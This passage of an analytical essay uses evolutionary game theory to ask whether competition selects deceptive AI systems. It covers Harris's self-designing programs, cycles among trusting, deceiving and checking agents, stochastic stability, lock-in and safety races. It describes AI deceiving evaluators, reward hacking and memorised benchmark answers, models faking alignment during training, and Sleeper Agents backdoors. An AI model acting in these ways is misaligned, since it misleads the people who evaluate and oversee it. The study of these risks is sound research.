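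Biologists also routinely reason from end states, often successfully. *A Tale of Two Classics* gives the example of sunflowers, which turn towards the sun because selection favoured plants that did. One can understand this without knowing how the stem bends, and Friedman's argument about firms has the same form. But the biologist is explaining a result that selection has already produced, while Hendrycks is predicting the result of a process that has barely begun, so he can't use the outcome as evidence that selection will produce it.

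Huttegger and Zollman accept much of this defence. They call equilibrium concepts "indispensable tools" for a first understanding, and object only to concluding that evolution is likely to produce a state just because it is an equilibrium. They test whether the same state remains important across many different models of the process. This partly answers the worry about adjustable models, since a result that holds under imitation, mutation and learning is unlikely to depend on one convenient modelling choice.

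Sometimes equilibrium analysis is enough by itself. In the honest/deceptive game, there are two stable populations, which shows that the limit argument is incomplete. If deceiving an honest partner has a payoff of 5 and agents meet at random, any process that spreads the behaviour with the higher payoff will move a mixed population towards deception. The details of the process mainly affect how long this takes.

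Cowen's two features affect which payoff is realistic. If people drop assistants that deceive them, or withhold payment until they have checked the work, deceiving an honest partner may earn 3 instead of 5.

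## Whether selection reaches the fittest design

Even if everyone agreed on the payoffs, selection might not find or keep the fittest type. A very fit program can design poor successors, a problem covered by Harris's theory of self-designing AIs. A type can also be the fittest in one population and among the least fit in another, because fitness can depend on which other types are present. Evolutionary game theory covers this second problem.

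### When successors differ from their parents

Harris takes fitness itself as the trait in the Price equation. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so the equation becomes

$$\Delta \bar f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f} + \frac{E(f\,\Delta f)}{\bar f},$$

where $\Delta f$ is the average gap between a program's fitness and that of its successors. If every successor is an exact copy, the last term is zero. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls, and it rises until only the fittest of the original types remain. This is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.

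Suppose half of all programs have a fitness of 1 and half have a fitness of 3, so the average is 2 and the variance is 1. With exact copying, the average rises to 2.5 after one generation. Now suppose the fitter programs redesign themselves badly, and their successors have a fitness of only 2. The last term is then −0.75 and the average falls to 1.75, even though selection is just as strong.

In biology most mutations do harm, so selection pushes fitness up while mutation pushes it down. A population can then settle away from the highest peak, which biologists call survival of the flattest. Let $f_{\max}$ be the fitness at the top of a peak, $d$ the number of traits that vary, and $\nu$ the variance of mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. In Harris's version, a lineage centred on the peak multiplies in each generation by

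$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\nu}{4}}-\tfrac{\sqrt{\nu}}{2}\right)^{d}.$$

In a two-trait example, one fitness peak has height 4 but is only as wide as a typical mutation, while another has height 2 and is ten times wider. The lineage on the taller peak multiplies by about 1.53 per generation because mutations carry most of its offspring off the peak. The lineage on the lower peak multiplies by about 1.81, so the less fit design wins. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

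Something similar could happen to AI designs that work only when many settings are exactly right. If small changes make a skilled deceiver easy to catch, a less profitable but sturdier honest design could spread faster. But this is a guess, and the honest design could just as well be the fragile one. Harris also doubts that the biological model suits AI that designs its own successors. DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, while an AI may design a successor that has little in common with it.

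### A tree of programs

He therefore replaces mutation with a tree that grows from one starting program. When program $m$ runs, it proposes program $n$ as its successor with probability $Q_{nm}$, which depends only on how $m$ works. People control $f_m$, the computing resources they give to $m$'s successors. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$, then

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t),$$

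and a program's share is its amount divided by the total. Branches never rejoin. The number of different programs that fit into a terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so Harris treats a return to an earlier design as essentially impossible.

Fitness need not rise in this model. The simplest example is a tree with a single line, where each program proposes exactly one successor. If successive programs have fitness 1, ½, ¼ and so on, fitness falls towards zero. Selection can't prevent this, because there is never more than one type to choose from.

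Why would a capable AI design a worse successor? It could misjudge its own changes. Harris adds that a temporary loss of fitness may be a necessary step towards later success, which makes immediate fitness a poor guide to which programs win. He uses the lineage exponent instead, which is the average growth factor per generation of all of a program's descendants in the very long run:

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{s-1} \bar f_n(t)\right)^{1/s}.$$

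Here $\bar f_n(t)$ is the average fitness of program $n$'s descendants after $t$ generations. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1.2. A leaves four times as many immediate successors as B, but B has the higher lineage exponent, and its descendants outnumber A's from generation 17 onwards.

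A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, so selection in this model gradually discards branches whose exponents have fallen. Sometimes, though, no line takes over permanently. For example, one line might switch between a fitness of 1 and a fitness of 2, with each stretch long enough to outweigh everything before it. A rival with a constant fitness of 1.5 would then alternate indefinitely between almost taking over and nearly vanishing.

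A program that performs well does not necessarily produce good successors, and this difference already matters to engineers. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its coding agents on coding benchmarks, which *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) justifies by noting that rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. *Hyperagents* (2026) explains that self-improvement then depends on better coders also being better at modifying themselves. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead judges an agent's potential by the combined performance of all its descendants.

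The limit argument needs the same correction. A system that grabs resources today will spread in the long run only if it also designs successors that do well.

### Locked copies

Harris next looks for conditions under which fitness does reach its maximum. A fairly weak condition is that every program has at least a fixed chance, $\eta$, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, for instance by proposing itself. If $\eta$ is 10%, the population's long-run growth factor is at least a tenth of the highest fitness any program can reach, though average fitness can still go up and down forever.

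The stronger condition, $\eta$-locking, requires every program to have at least a fixed chance $\eta$ of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only produces copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable level, $f^*$, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to $f^*$.

A numerical example illustrates the proof. If $f^*$ is 10 and $\eta$ is 10%, then among the locked copies with a fitness above 9.5, at least one line multiplies by more than 9.5 per generation. Everything else multiplies by at most 9.5. This is clear for programs with a fitness of 9.5 or less. An unlocked program with a higher fitness sends at least a tenth of its successors into the locked group, so it adds at most 9 to the rest. The locked group therefore takes over. The same reasoning works for any other level below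 10.

This limit theorem holds, but it is weaker than the claim that selection finds the fittest design. The maximum is only the highest fitness reachable from the starting program, and a different starting program may lead to a lower maximum. Near the maximum, the population also consists almost entirely of locked copies, which no longer design anything new.

Without an upper limit on fitness, the result fails. New programs can keep appearing that are so fit that their successors far outnumber all earlier locked copies, even though most of those successors are useless. A fraction of the population close to $1-\eta$ can then have zero fitness at any time, even as average fitness becomes enormous. Harris leaves open whether average fitness can keep dropping back to low levels.

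An upper limit seems plausible for AI, since people have limited computing power to allocate. Locking is more doubtful. Although developers can store a model exactly, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every agent it has found, the theorem requires copies to keep reproducing at the same rate forever, and people's needs change. A perfect copy of a customer-service agent loses fitness if the company using it stops selling the product it supports.

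### When usefulness and deception both pay

Harris applies the theorem to programs that vary in two respects, how capable they are and how they deceive the people who evaluate them. He assumes that the two contributions to fitness add up,

$$f = f_C + f_D,$$

and that programs pass on capability and deception independently. A deceptive program is then neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. Under locking and bounded fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum.

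Suppose capability can add at most 10 to a program's fitness and deception at most 2. Total fitness converges to 12, which requires the maximum of both. A population of perfectly capable but honest programs would have a fitness of only 10, so selection doesn't stop there, even though deception contributes much less than capability.

The contribution of deception to fitness reaches its maximum, but the amount of deception may not. If evaluators catch frequent liars and cut their resources, the best strategy may be to lie rarely and only when it is safe. If they catch every lie, the maximum contribution is zero and the best strategy is honesty.

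Whether capability and deception vary independently matters just as much. Suppose that every point a program gains from deception lowers its capability by 1.5 points, perhaps because it has to keep track of its lies. The combination of 10 and 2 is then impossible, and the fittest program doesn't deceive at all. If deception instead requires the same planning skills that make a program useful, capability and deception will rise together even sooner. Whether deception reduces capability or relies on the same skills is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

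The model also makes some assumptions that apply beyond deception:

- A program's fitness is a fixed number, whatever other programs exist.
- The equations follow expected amounts. A design with a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing still gets a tiny share from which it can grow, whereas in a real population of a few thousand programs it would probably never appear.
- Lines of development never merge, although real developers combine code from different systems.

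Harris acknowledges that the programs in his model don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another's strategies, and that programs and people don't adapt to each other. He also gives no rate of convergence, so the theorem would hold whether convergence took ten generations or ten billion.

Convergence to maximum fitness wouldn't guarantee a good outcome either. If average usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has an upper and a lower limit, expected usefulness converges to its value at maximum fitness. But if a single badly misaligned program can cause a catastrophe, it isn't enough for the share of such programs to shrink towards zero.

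### Would objective criteria help?

Harris provisionally advises allocating resources by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgment. If no person's opinion affects a program's reproduction, the program gains nothing by manipulating opinions. He accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the test (reward hacking), but expects this not to promote deception of human evaluators specifically.

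In the coding example from Mallen and Shlegeris, following Harris's advice would mean dropping the judge and keeping the tests. That would remove the incentive to flatter the judge, but faulty tests would still reward agents that exploit them.

Hacking a test is also harder to separate from deceiving people than the advice suggests. An agent that recognises a benchmark and gives memorised answers gets a high score, and people who read the score then believe that it can do the work. This counts as deception even though no person judged the answers, because the agent gained resources by causing a false belief. Human judgment is also involved whenever people decide which benchmark to use or when to replace it.

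Many things people want from AI, such as sound advice on an unfamiliar problem, have no objective test, so selecting only for what a benchmark measures would leave them to chance. Such selection therefore works well for tasks with answers that a program can check, such as factoring numbers, but is much weaker for the work where deception would do the most harm.

### A cycle of trusting, deceiving and checking

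Harris gives each program a fixed fitness, so there is always a highest fitness level. If fitness instead depends on the rest of the population, there may be no fittest design.

Suppose AI agents that do business with one another come in three types. Trusting agents accept whatever they hear. Deceiving agents exploit trusting ones. Checking agents catch deceivers, but lose business to trusting agents, which don't spend anything on checks. With invented payoffs, this is rock-paper-scissors:

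| | against trusting | against deceiving | against checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusting | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| deceiving | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| checking | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is always the other's loss, so the average payoff is always zero. Writing $T$, $D$ and $C$ for the three shares, the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = T(C-D), \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = D(T-C), \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = C(D-T).$$

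The only Nash equilibrium is one-third of each type. But the three growth rates in brackets add up to zero, so the product $T \times D \times C$ never changes. At equilibrium the product is $1/27$, or about 0.037. A population that starts with 60% trusting, 30% deceiving and 10% checking agents has a product of 0.018, so it can never reach the equilibrium.

Instead, the population cycles. Deceivers multiply at first because most agents are trusting. Their spread gives checkers an advantage, and once checkers have reduced the number of deceivers, trusting agents do best again. Each type's share reaches its highest or lowest point when the other two shares are equal. Solving for those points shows that each share varies between about 9% and 67%.

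Each type's share averages one-third over a full cycle, which matches the equilibrium, but at most moments the shares are far from one-third. Someone who sampled the population at the wrong time might conclude that deceivers had nearly taken over or nearly disappeared. The average may be all that matters if harm rises in proportion to the number of deceivers, but the peak matters much more if a majority of deceivers could do lasting damage.

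Selection never stops in this population, but the average payoff doesn't improve. Fisher's theorem doesn't apply because each type's fitness changes as the mix of types changes.

The exact cycle depends on the payoffs and on how the population changes. If a win adds more to an agent's payoff than a loss subtracts, the population spirals in towards one-third of each type. If a loss subtracts more, the swings widen until each type in turn makes up nearly the whole population. The swings also widen in the zero-sum game if the population changes in separate generations, as it would with model releases, instead of continuously. The cycle shows that equilibrium can fail as a prediction, but forecasting what AI agents would do requires knowing their real payoffs.

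Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles in groups of randomly paired people, although Nash equilibrium predicts that everyone will choose at random. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, groups of 12 people played 100 rounds and strayed far from an even mix of moves more often when winning paid only slightly more than tying. Nash equilibrium predicts one-third of each move in every version of the game, but evolutionary models predict this difference, because a small prize for winning makes the penalty for losing relatively large.

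### Inferior designs that survive

Competition does not always remove a type that is worse than some other type in every possible population. Game theorists call such a strategy strictly dominated. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) prove in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* that it can survive indefinitely under a very wide range of evolutionary processes.

In a variant of the same cycle, a win adds 1 to an agent's payoff and a loss subtracts 2. The variant also includes wasteful checkers, which behave exactly like checkers but always earn 0.3 less. Agents occasionally compare their payoff with that of another strategy and switch at a rate proportional to the gain. When nearly everyone is deceiving, a deceiver earns about 0, a checker about 1 and a wasteful checker about 0.7. Deceivers therefore switch to both kinds of checking, and about 41% of those who switch choose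 the wasteful kind.

Wasteful checkers gradually switch to ordinary checking, but before they have all switched, the next wave of deceivers leads more agents to take up wasteful checking. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's simulations of this game, the inferior strategy repeatedly made up at least 10% of the population when its disadvantage was 0.31 or less, and at least 1% when its disadvantage was up to 0.66. When agents instead compared a strategy with the population average, these limits fell to 0.14 and 0.22.

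Their general proof needs only four conditions:

- Small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in behaviour.
- Strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow.
- The population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium.
- If the best strategy is one that nobody uses, some agents discover it.

Pure imitation violates the last two, since nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of wasteful to ordinary checkers shrinks steadily, and the wasteful ones die out. But when Hofbauer and Sandholm mixed 90% imitation with 10% direct comparison of strategies, a slightly inferior strategy survived. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) later showed in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* that inferior strategies can survive even under some forms of pure imitation, if the way agents choose whom to copy favours rare or common strategies.

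Developers mostly imitate successful products and occasionally try something new, so the mixed case is probably closer to AI than pure imitation is. In an earlier calculation, a group that gave up 1% of its resources every period for its values ended up with almost nothing, but that calculation assumed steady compound growth. If customers and developers never stop switching between designs, a design with a small, permanent handicap could keep a substantial share of the market. That handicap could equally be a scruple about lying or a harmful habit that helps nobody.

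Inferior strategies survive only while the population keeps changing, because once payoffs settle, agents can find the best strategy by following even simple rules. Their survival also requires at least three strategies. The honest/deceptive game has only two, so the population can't cycle, and honesty still dies out when deceiving an honest partner has a payoff of 5. Hofbauer and Sandholm don't expect agents to use a strategy they know is dominated, but they doubt that agents in large, complicated games can always recognize one.

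### Chaos between two learners

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found that two players who learn rock-paper-scissors from experience can behave unpredictably, whereas a cycle is predictable. Each player used reinforcement learning, choosing a move more often if it had earned more than that player's average. In the limit of many small adjustments, each player's move probabilities follow a replicator equation that depends on the other player's move probabilities.

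Sato and colleagues varied only the payoff for a tie. When a tie gave both players nothing, their habits moved in regular loops around the equilibrium. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that one player gained a little from a tie and the other lost the same amount. Their example is two broadcasters competing for the same audience. One makes better programmes of every kind, so it wins when both show sport.

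Of the five starting points with detailed figures, three led to chaos when a tie was worth 0.25 and four when it was worth 0.5. In the most chaotic case at 0.25, the gap between two paths that started very close together doubled about every 14 units of the model's time. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that no one could reliably predict which kind would follow from a measurement of the starting point.

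If a tie wasn't zero-sum, the players switched from rock to paper to scissors and stayed near each move for longer and longer.

More intelligence might not help players reach an equilibrium. If one player's learning is regular, the other can predict and exploit it, so regular behaviour shouldn't last among clever players. Chaotic behaviour gives an opponent nothing to exploit. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach a Nash equilibrium or become chaotic.

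The chaos in this game does little damage, because each player's average payoff is the same as at equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a more harmful case, in which agents have closely aligned interests but adjust in steps of fixed size. They fail to coordinate, use common resources inefficiently and do worse on average than at equilibrium. For AI systems that share roads or computing power, this is arguably more worrying than chaos between opponents.

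*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studies games with random payoffs and many possible actions. It finds that the range of conditions under which learning settles down shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. But *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, with enough players, a simple process reaches a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no player needs to randomise, in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one.

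The two results don't conflict, because they concern different learning rules and different sets of games. But they make it hard to generalize about AI agents, whose payoffs are not random and whose learning is far more complicated than in either model. *Coupled Replicator Equations* shows that memory alone can change the outcome, since the same kind of system can settle into stable cycles or a different form of chaos when learners gradually forget.

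### Games where convergence can't be guaranteed

Failure to reach equilibrium is not always the result of a poor learning rule. Economists spent decades looking for a rule that would always lead to equilibrium, but Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that in some games no such rule exists.

Their main example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of all possible strategies is solid, like a ball. If every starting point flowed smoothly to the loop and the loop attracted everything near it, the process would amount to shrinking the ball onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible. Some starting points must therefore lead somewhere else.

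An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), extends the result to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In some games with payoffs between 0 and 1, no process converges even when that amount is about 0.09. The result still holds after small changes to the payoffs, so these games are not isolated cases.

The theorem covers only processes without randomness or memory. AI training usually has both, and some random processes do reach approximate equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, add that the proof for exact equilibria relies on a game with special numerical coincidences and on a very demanding definition of convergence. Almost all games lack such coincidences, and the paper describes rules that always reach an equilibrium in those games.

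The simplest rule is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but players would first have to find the equilibrium. No efficient method can do that for every game unless P and PPAD, two classes of problem that computer scientists expect to differ, are the same. Biggar and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that every rule that always converges has this defect, so that even a single step would be too hard to compute.

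The two papers' results rule out a general guarantee that players will eventually reach an equilibrium, whatever the game and however they learn. They don't show that competition between AI systems will fail to reach one. In the honest/deceptive game, for example, the replicator equation leads to an equilibrium from every starting point. Anyone who predicts an equilibrium among AI agents, whether reassuring or alarming, has to explain why those agents would reach it.

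*α-Rank* ranks AI agents by simulating evolution with rare mutations and measuring how much time the population spends with each strategy. In one test case, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The simulated populations spend half their time at each of the two coordinated outcomes and almost none anywhere else.

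## Which end state competition reaches, and how long it takes

α-Rank measures the share of time a population spends in each state, but not how long the population takes to reach a state or how long it then stays there. For decisions about AI, these durations matter at least as much as the shares.

### How long a takeover takes

The simplest case is also the most favourable to the limit argument. Suppose deceptive systems leave 10% more successors than honest ones, whatever the mix. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. For deceptive systems to go from 1% of the population to 99%, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. With an advantage of $s$, the number of generations this takes is

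$$T = \frac{\ln 9801}{\ln(1+s)},$$

which is about 96 when $s$ is 10% and about 924 when it is 1%. The time in years depends on what counts as a generation:

| Advantage | Generations | One a year | One a week | One a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 | 23 years | 5 months | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 96 | 96 years | 22 months | 3 months |
| 1% | 924 | 924 years | 18 years | 2.5 years |

If a generation is a yearly model release, a 10% advantage takes most of a century to play out, and the payoffs will almost certainly change before then. If a generation is a daily revision of an agent's prompt, the same advantage takes only three months, and a regulator might not notice in time. But a fast process can lose its progress, because prompts tuned for one model may stop working when a company moves its agents to another. Few companies are likely to keep the same model for the 2.5 years that a 1% advantage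 takes with daily revisions.

These figures assume that deceptive systems already make up 1% of the population. If they start as one in a million, they need another 97 generations at a 10% advantage to reach 1%. A lone newcomer may also disappear by chance. In a standard model where each step copies one agent and removes another, a newcomer with a 10% advantage has only about a 9% chance of taking over a large population. If such newcomers appear once every 100 generations, the average wait for one that succeeds is about 1,100 generations, much longer than the takeover itself.

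A constant advantage is also unusual. When deceiving an honest partner has a payoff of 5 in the honest/deceptive game, deceivers start with an advantage of about 26%, which grows as they spread because honest agents meet more of them. They go from 1% to 99% of the population in 21 generations. If every agent also gets a payoff of 36 from business in which honesty makes no difference, this takes about 250 generations. The speed therefore depends on how much of a system's success comes from dealings in which honesty matters, a factor that verbal versions of the limit argument rarely include.

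### Rare errors and the very long run

When a game has two stable end states, the starting mix of strategies determines which one selection reaches. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) showed that random errors can override the starting mix if the process runs long enough. Eventually, enough agents err at once to push the population out of whichever state it is in. If one state takes more errors to leave than the other, the population spends almost all its time there as errors become rarer. That state is called stochastically stable. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* credits Foster and Young with introducing the concept.

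Suppose 30 agents play the original honest/deceptive game, in which honesty does better when more than two-thirds of agents are honest. In each period, every agent chooses the type that earns more against the previous period's mix, or honesty if the two earn the same. Each agent has a 1% chance of choosing the other type by mistake.

If all 30 agents are honest and ten err, exactly two-thirds are still honest, so everyone returns to honesty. If eleven err, everyone becomes deceptive, and returning to honesty then takes 20 simultaneous errors. As errors become rarer, eleven simultaneous errors become more likely relative to 20, so the all-deceptive state is stochastically stable.

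Even a population that starts all honest ends up deceptive almost all the time, but only after an average wait of about $2 \times 10^{14}$ periods, because the chance of at least eleven errors in one period is about $4.6 \times 10^{-15}$. If the agents revised their choices once a second, the wait would be roughly 7 million years. The result seems to support the limit argument strongly only if this wait is ignored.

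The wait depends heavily on the error rate and the number of agents. If agents err 10% of the time instead of 1%, it falls to about 11,000 periods. With 300 agents and 1% errors, it rises to about $10^{121}$ periods.

The calculation also assumes that agents err independently, which seems doubtful for AI agents that run on the same model. If a faulty update makes half of them deceptive at once, and such an update happens once in 10,000 periods, the average wait is about 10,000 periods, far shorter than the wait for that many separate errors to coincide.

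*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) examined how the time players take to reach the end state depends on who meets whom. As in the model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, errors lead players towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a game with two choices, this is the equilibrium whose choice earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to make either choice. Here, deception is risk-dominant because it earns an average of 2.5, while honesty earns 2.

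The 30 agents could instead sit on a ring, where each deals only with its two neighbours. An honest agent with one honest and one deceptive neighbour earns 4 in total, but it would earn 5 by deceiving both. Two adjacent agents erring in the same period are therefore enough to start deception spreading in both directions. There are 30 adjacent pairs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of erring together, so this happens about once in 330 periods. Deception then reaches everyone in about 14 more periods. A single error can also be enough if a neighbour reacts before the mistaken agent corrects itself, so the wait may be shorter.

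The payoffs and the error rate are the same as before, but the wait has fallen from $2 \times 10^{14}$ periods to a few hundred. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* concludes that history largely determines play in large populations that mix evenly, while evolutionary forces may determine it among small sets of neighbours. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* finds the same theme across research on how new behaviour spreads, with a behaviour able to establish itself quickly in a small, close-knit group and spread from there. It would help to know whether each AI agent deals with thousands of others or with a few regular partners.

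Even the answer for the very long run can depend on how one takes the limit. In a random-matching model described in *Long-run behavior of games with many players*, one equilibrium prevails if errors vanish while the population stays fixed, and a different one prevails if the population grows without limit while the error rate stays fixed. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* reports that in some spatial games with three strategies, players may almost never use the stochastically stable strategy at a given low error rate. A forecast for AI therefore needs actual values for the population size and error rate.

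### AI agents that police one another

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) applies stochastic stability to populations of AI agents. In its model, AI farmers grow either barley or hops and have to trade with a farmer of the other crop to make beer. Each farmer then sends some beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Farmers that invest more are more likely to take over farms that become free, so generosity to people always slows growth.

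Suppose altruistic farmers send half their beer to people and trade with anyone, while selfish farmers send none. The altruists then expand half as fast. If every farm changed hands each round, the share of selfish farmers would rise from 1% to 99% in about 13 rounds.

Chassang's recursive enforcers also share with people, but they trade only with farmers who follow the same rule, including its restriction on trade. If they make up a share $\mu$ of the population, each finds a willing partner with probability $\mu$ and invests half its beer. A selfish farmer finds one with probability $1-\mu$ and invests everything. Enforcers therefore expand faster only if

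$$\frac{\mu}{2} > 1-\mu,$$

that is, if they make up more than two-thirds of the population. They can resist a few selfish newcomers, but large enough shocks favour the selfish farmers, whose basin of attraction is bigger. In Chassang's simulations with language models, recursive enforcers kept sharing for longer than altruists did, but eventually collapsed, and steeply.

Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic enforcer, which shares with people and shuns outsiders only when enough other farmers do the same. It avoids the losses from enforcement while it is in the minority, and suitable versions are stochastically stable. In the simulations, they sustained more sharing for longer than the alternatives.

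The remedy has a serious drawback, because people receive nothing from pragmatic enforcers while the enforcers are in the minority. It also works only if each agent can read the others' principles before trading. An agent that could fake its principles would get the benefits of trade without sharing.

### Lock-in

A state can also be hard to leave because it becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Economists call this increasing returns, and W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that it can allow small early events to determine which technology wins.

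Suppose companies choose, one at a time and in random order, between two designs for AI agents. Half prefer design A by 3 points, and half prefer design B by 3 points. Each existing user adds 1 point to a design, perhaps because more tools then work with it. Once A is four users ahead, even companies that would otherwise prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. On average, one design locks in after 16 companies have chosen. If the first two happen to prefer A, A's chance of locking in is already 75%.

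If an honest design competes with a deceptive one, early luck determines which one everybody uses, so an observer can infer little from the outcome about which design was fitter at the start.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets can escape bad choices. In 1990 they re-examined the favourite example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was faster. They argued that if a better technology is worth more than the cost of switching, someone can profit by arranging the switch, for instance by owning the technology and subsidising its first users.

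This is a good reason to doubt that markets often get stuck with a product when its buyers would gain by replacing it. It is less reassuring when the product harms other people. A company that profits when its agents deceive strangers has little reason to pay for honest agents. Buyers who can't detect deception also won't reward a vendor for removing it.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, published in *Strategy Science*, describes lock-in that comes from learning. In its model, every firm in a market leaves its strategy to an AI agent, which chooses from perhaps trillions of business models and observes results only for those it tries. The market converges to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly but may be badly wrong about options it has never tried.

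For example, suppose an agent's current business model earns 10 a year. The agent thinks an alternative has a 10% chance of earning 15 and a 90% chance of earning 7. A one-year trial costs 2.2 on average and, if the agent keeps the better model afterwards, brings an average gain of 0.5 in each later year. Counting the trial year, an agent that plans six years ahead runs the trial, but one that plans five years ahead never does. If the alternative would earn 15, the agent with the five-year plan never finds out, and its data contain no sign of a mistake.

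People can end this lock-in by adding a new business model to the catalogue, which starts a new round of exploration. But when profits are high enough, managers rationally choose not to. Human control over AI therefore doesn't guarantee that people will use that control to change course. The model is entirely theoretical, and its authors know of no deployed AI system that handles a firm's whole strategy.

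### Path dependence in training

Path dependence may also affect whether a single training run produces a deceptive model, meaning one that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked whether such a model would emerge whatever path training took or only on some paths.

If training is strongly path-dependent, runs with very similar data can produce models with different motives, and the order in which a model learns things matters a great deal. A model that comes to want what its developers want before it understands its own training may keep that aim. If a model instead understands the training process while its aims are still crude, it has reason to act as if it shared its developers' aims. Once its behaviour earns full reward, training has little left to correct, so its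 crude aims are locked in.

If training is only weakly path-dependent, most runs produce roughly the same kind of model. The result then depends on which kind, among all those that behave well, is easiest for training to produce. Hubinger thought deception was a serious prospect whether path dependence was strong or weak, but the remedies differ. Developers could intervene early or discard a bad run and try again if path dependence is strong, but if it is weak, another run would probably give the same result.

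McCoy, Min and Linzen found direct evidence of path dependence in BERT, a small, old language model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned it 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting values of its final layer and the order of the examples. Every version scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on a simple test of whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66%. So models that look equally good on the standard test can have learned quite different rules. It is much less clear whether the motives of today's far larger models vary in this way.

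In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models. This supports the claim that deception is hard to remove once it is in place. It doesn't indicate how often ordinary training would produce deception, because the researchers trained the models to behave this way on purpose.

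### Short races and long ones

Developers can reduce the risk of locking in a bad model by testing more and retraining, but both take time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long term.

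Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found that the length of the race can determine whether unsafe conduct spreads. In their model, two developers work through $W$ rounds towards a large final prize $B$, and each round also brings a smaller benefit. A safe developer pays for precautions. An unsafe one skips them and works $s$ times as fast, but with probability $p_r$ it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. Others may also discover its conduct in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round. Developers tend to copy those who did better.

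Take a prize of 10,000, a benefit of 4 per round to be shared, and precautions that cost 1 per round. Unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, with a 60% chance of disaster and a 10% chance of discovery in each round. The paper's formulas then give these average payoffs per round to the developer in the left-hand column:

| | 100 rounds, against safe | 100 rounds, against unsafe | 1 million rounds, against safe | 1 million rounds, against unsafe |
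|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 51 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| unsafe | 61 | 31 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The short race is a prisoner's dilemma, because unsafe conduct earns more whether the opponent is safe or unsafe, but two safe developers would earn more than two unsafe ones. In the long race, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the everyday benefits matter more and safe conduct earns more against either kind of opponent. With these numbers, the advantage shifts from unsafe to safe conduct at around 22,000 rounds. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* calls the short races "AI sprints" and the long ones "AI marathons".

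In a short race, the per-round benefits are small enough to ignore. Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones if

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s},$$

but safe conduct is risk-dominant, and so prevails in the long run, only if

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, all developers would be better off if they all acted safely, but selection favours unsafe conduct.

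Within this range, the race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a disaster risk of about 67% and a stag hunt from there to 78%. In the stag hunt, unsafe conduct wins in the long run, but a safe population is stable against a single defector. A large group of developers that started out safe might therefore stay safe for a very long time, like the 30 honest agents.

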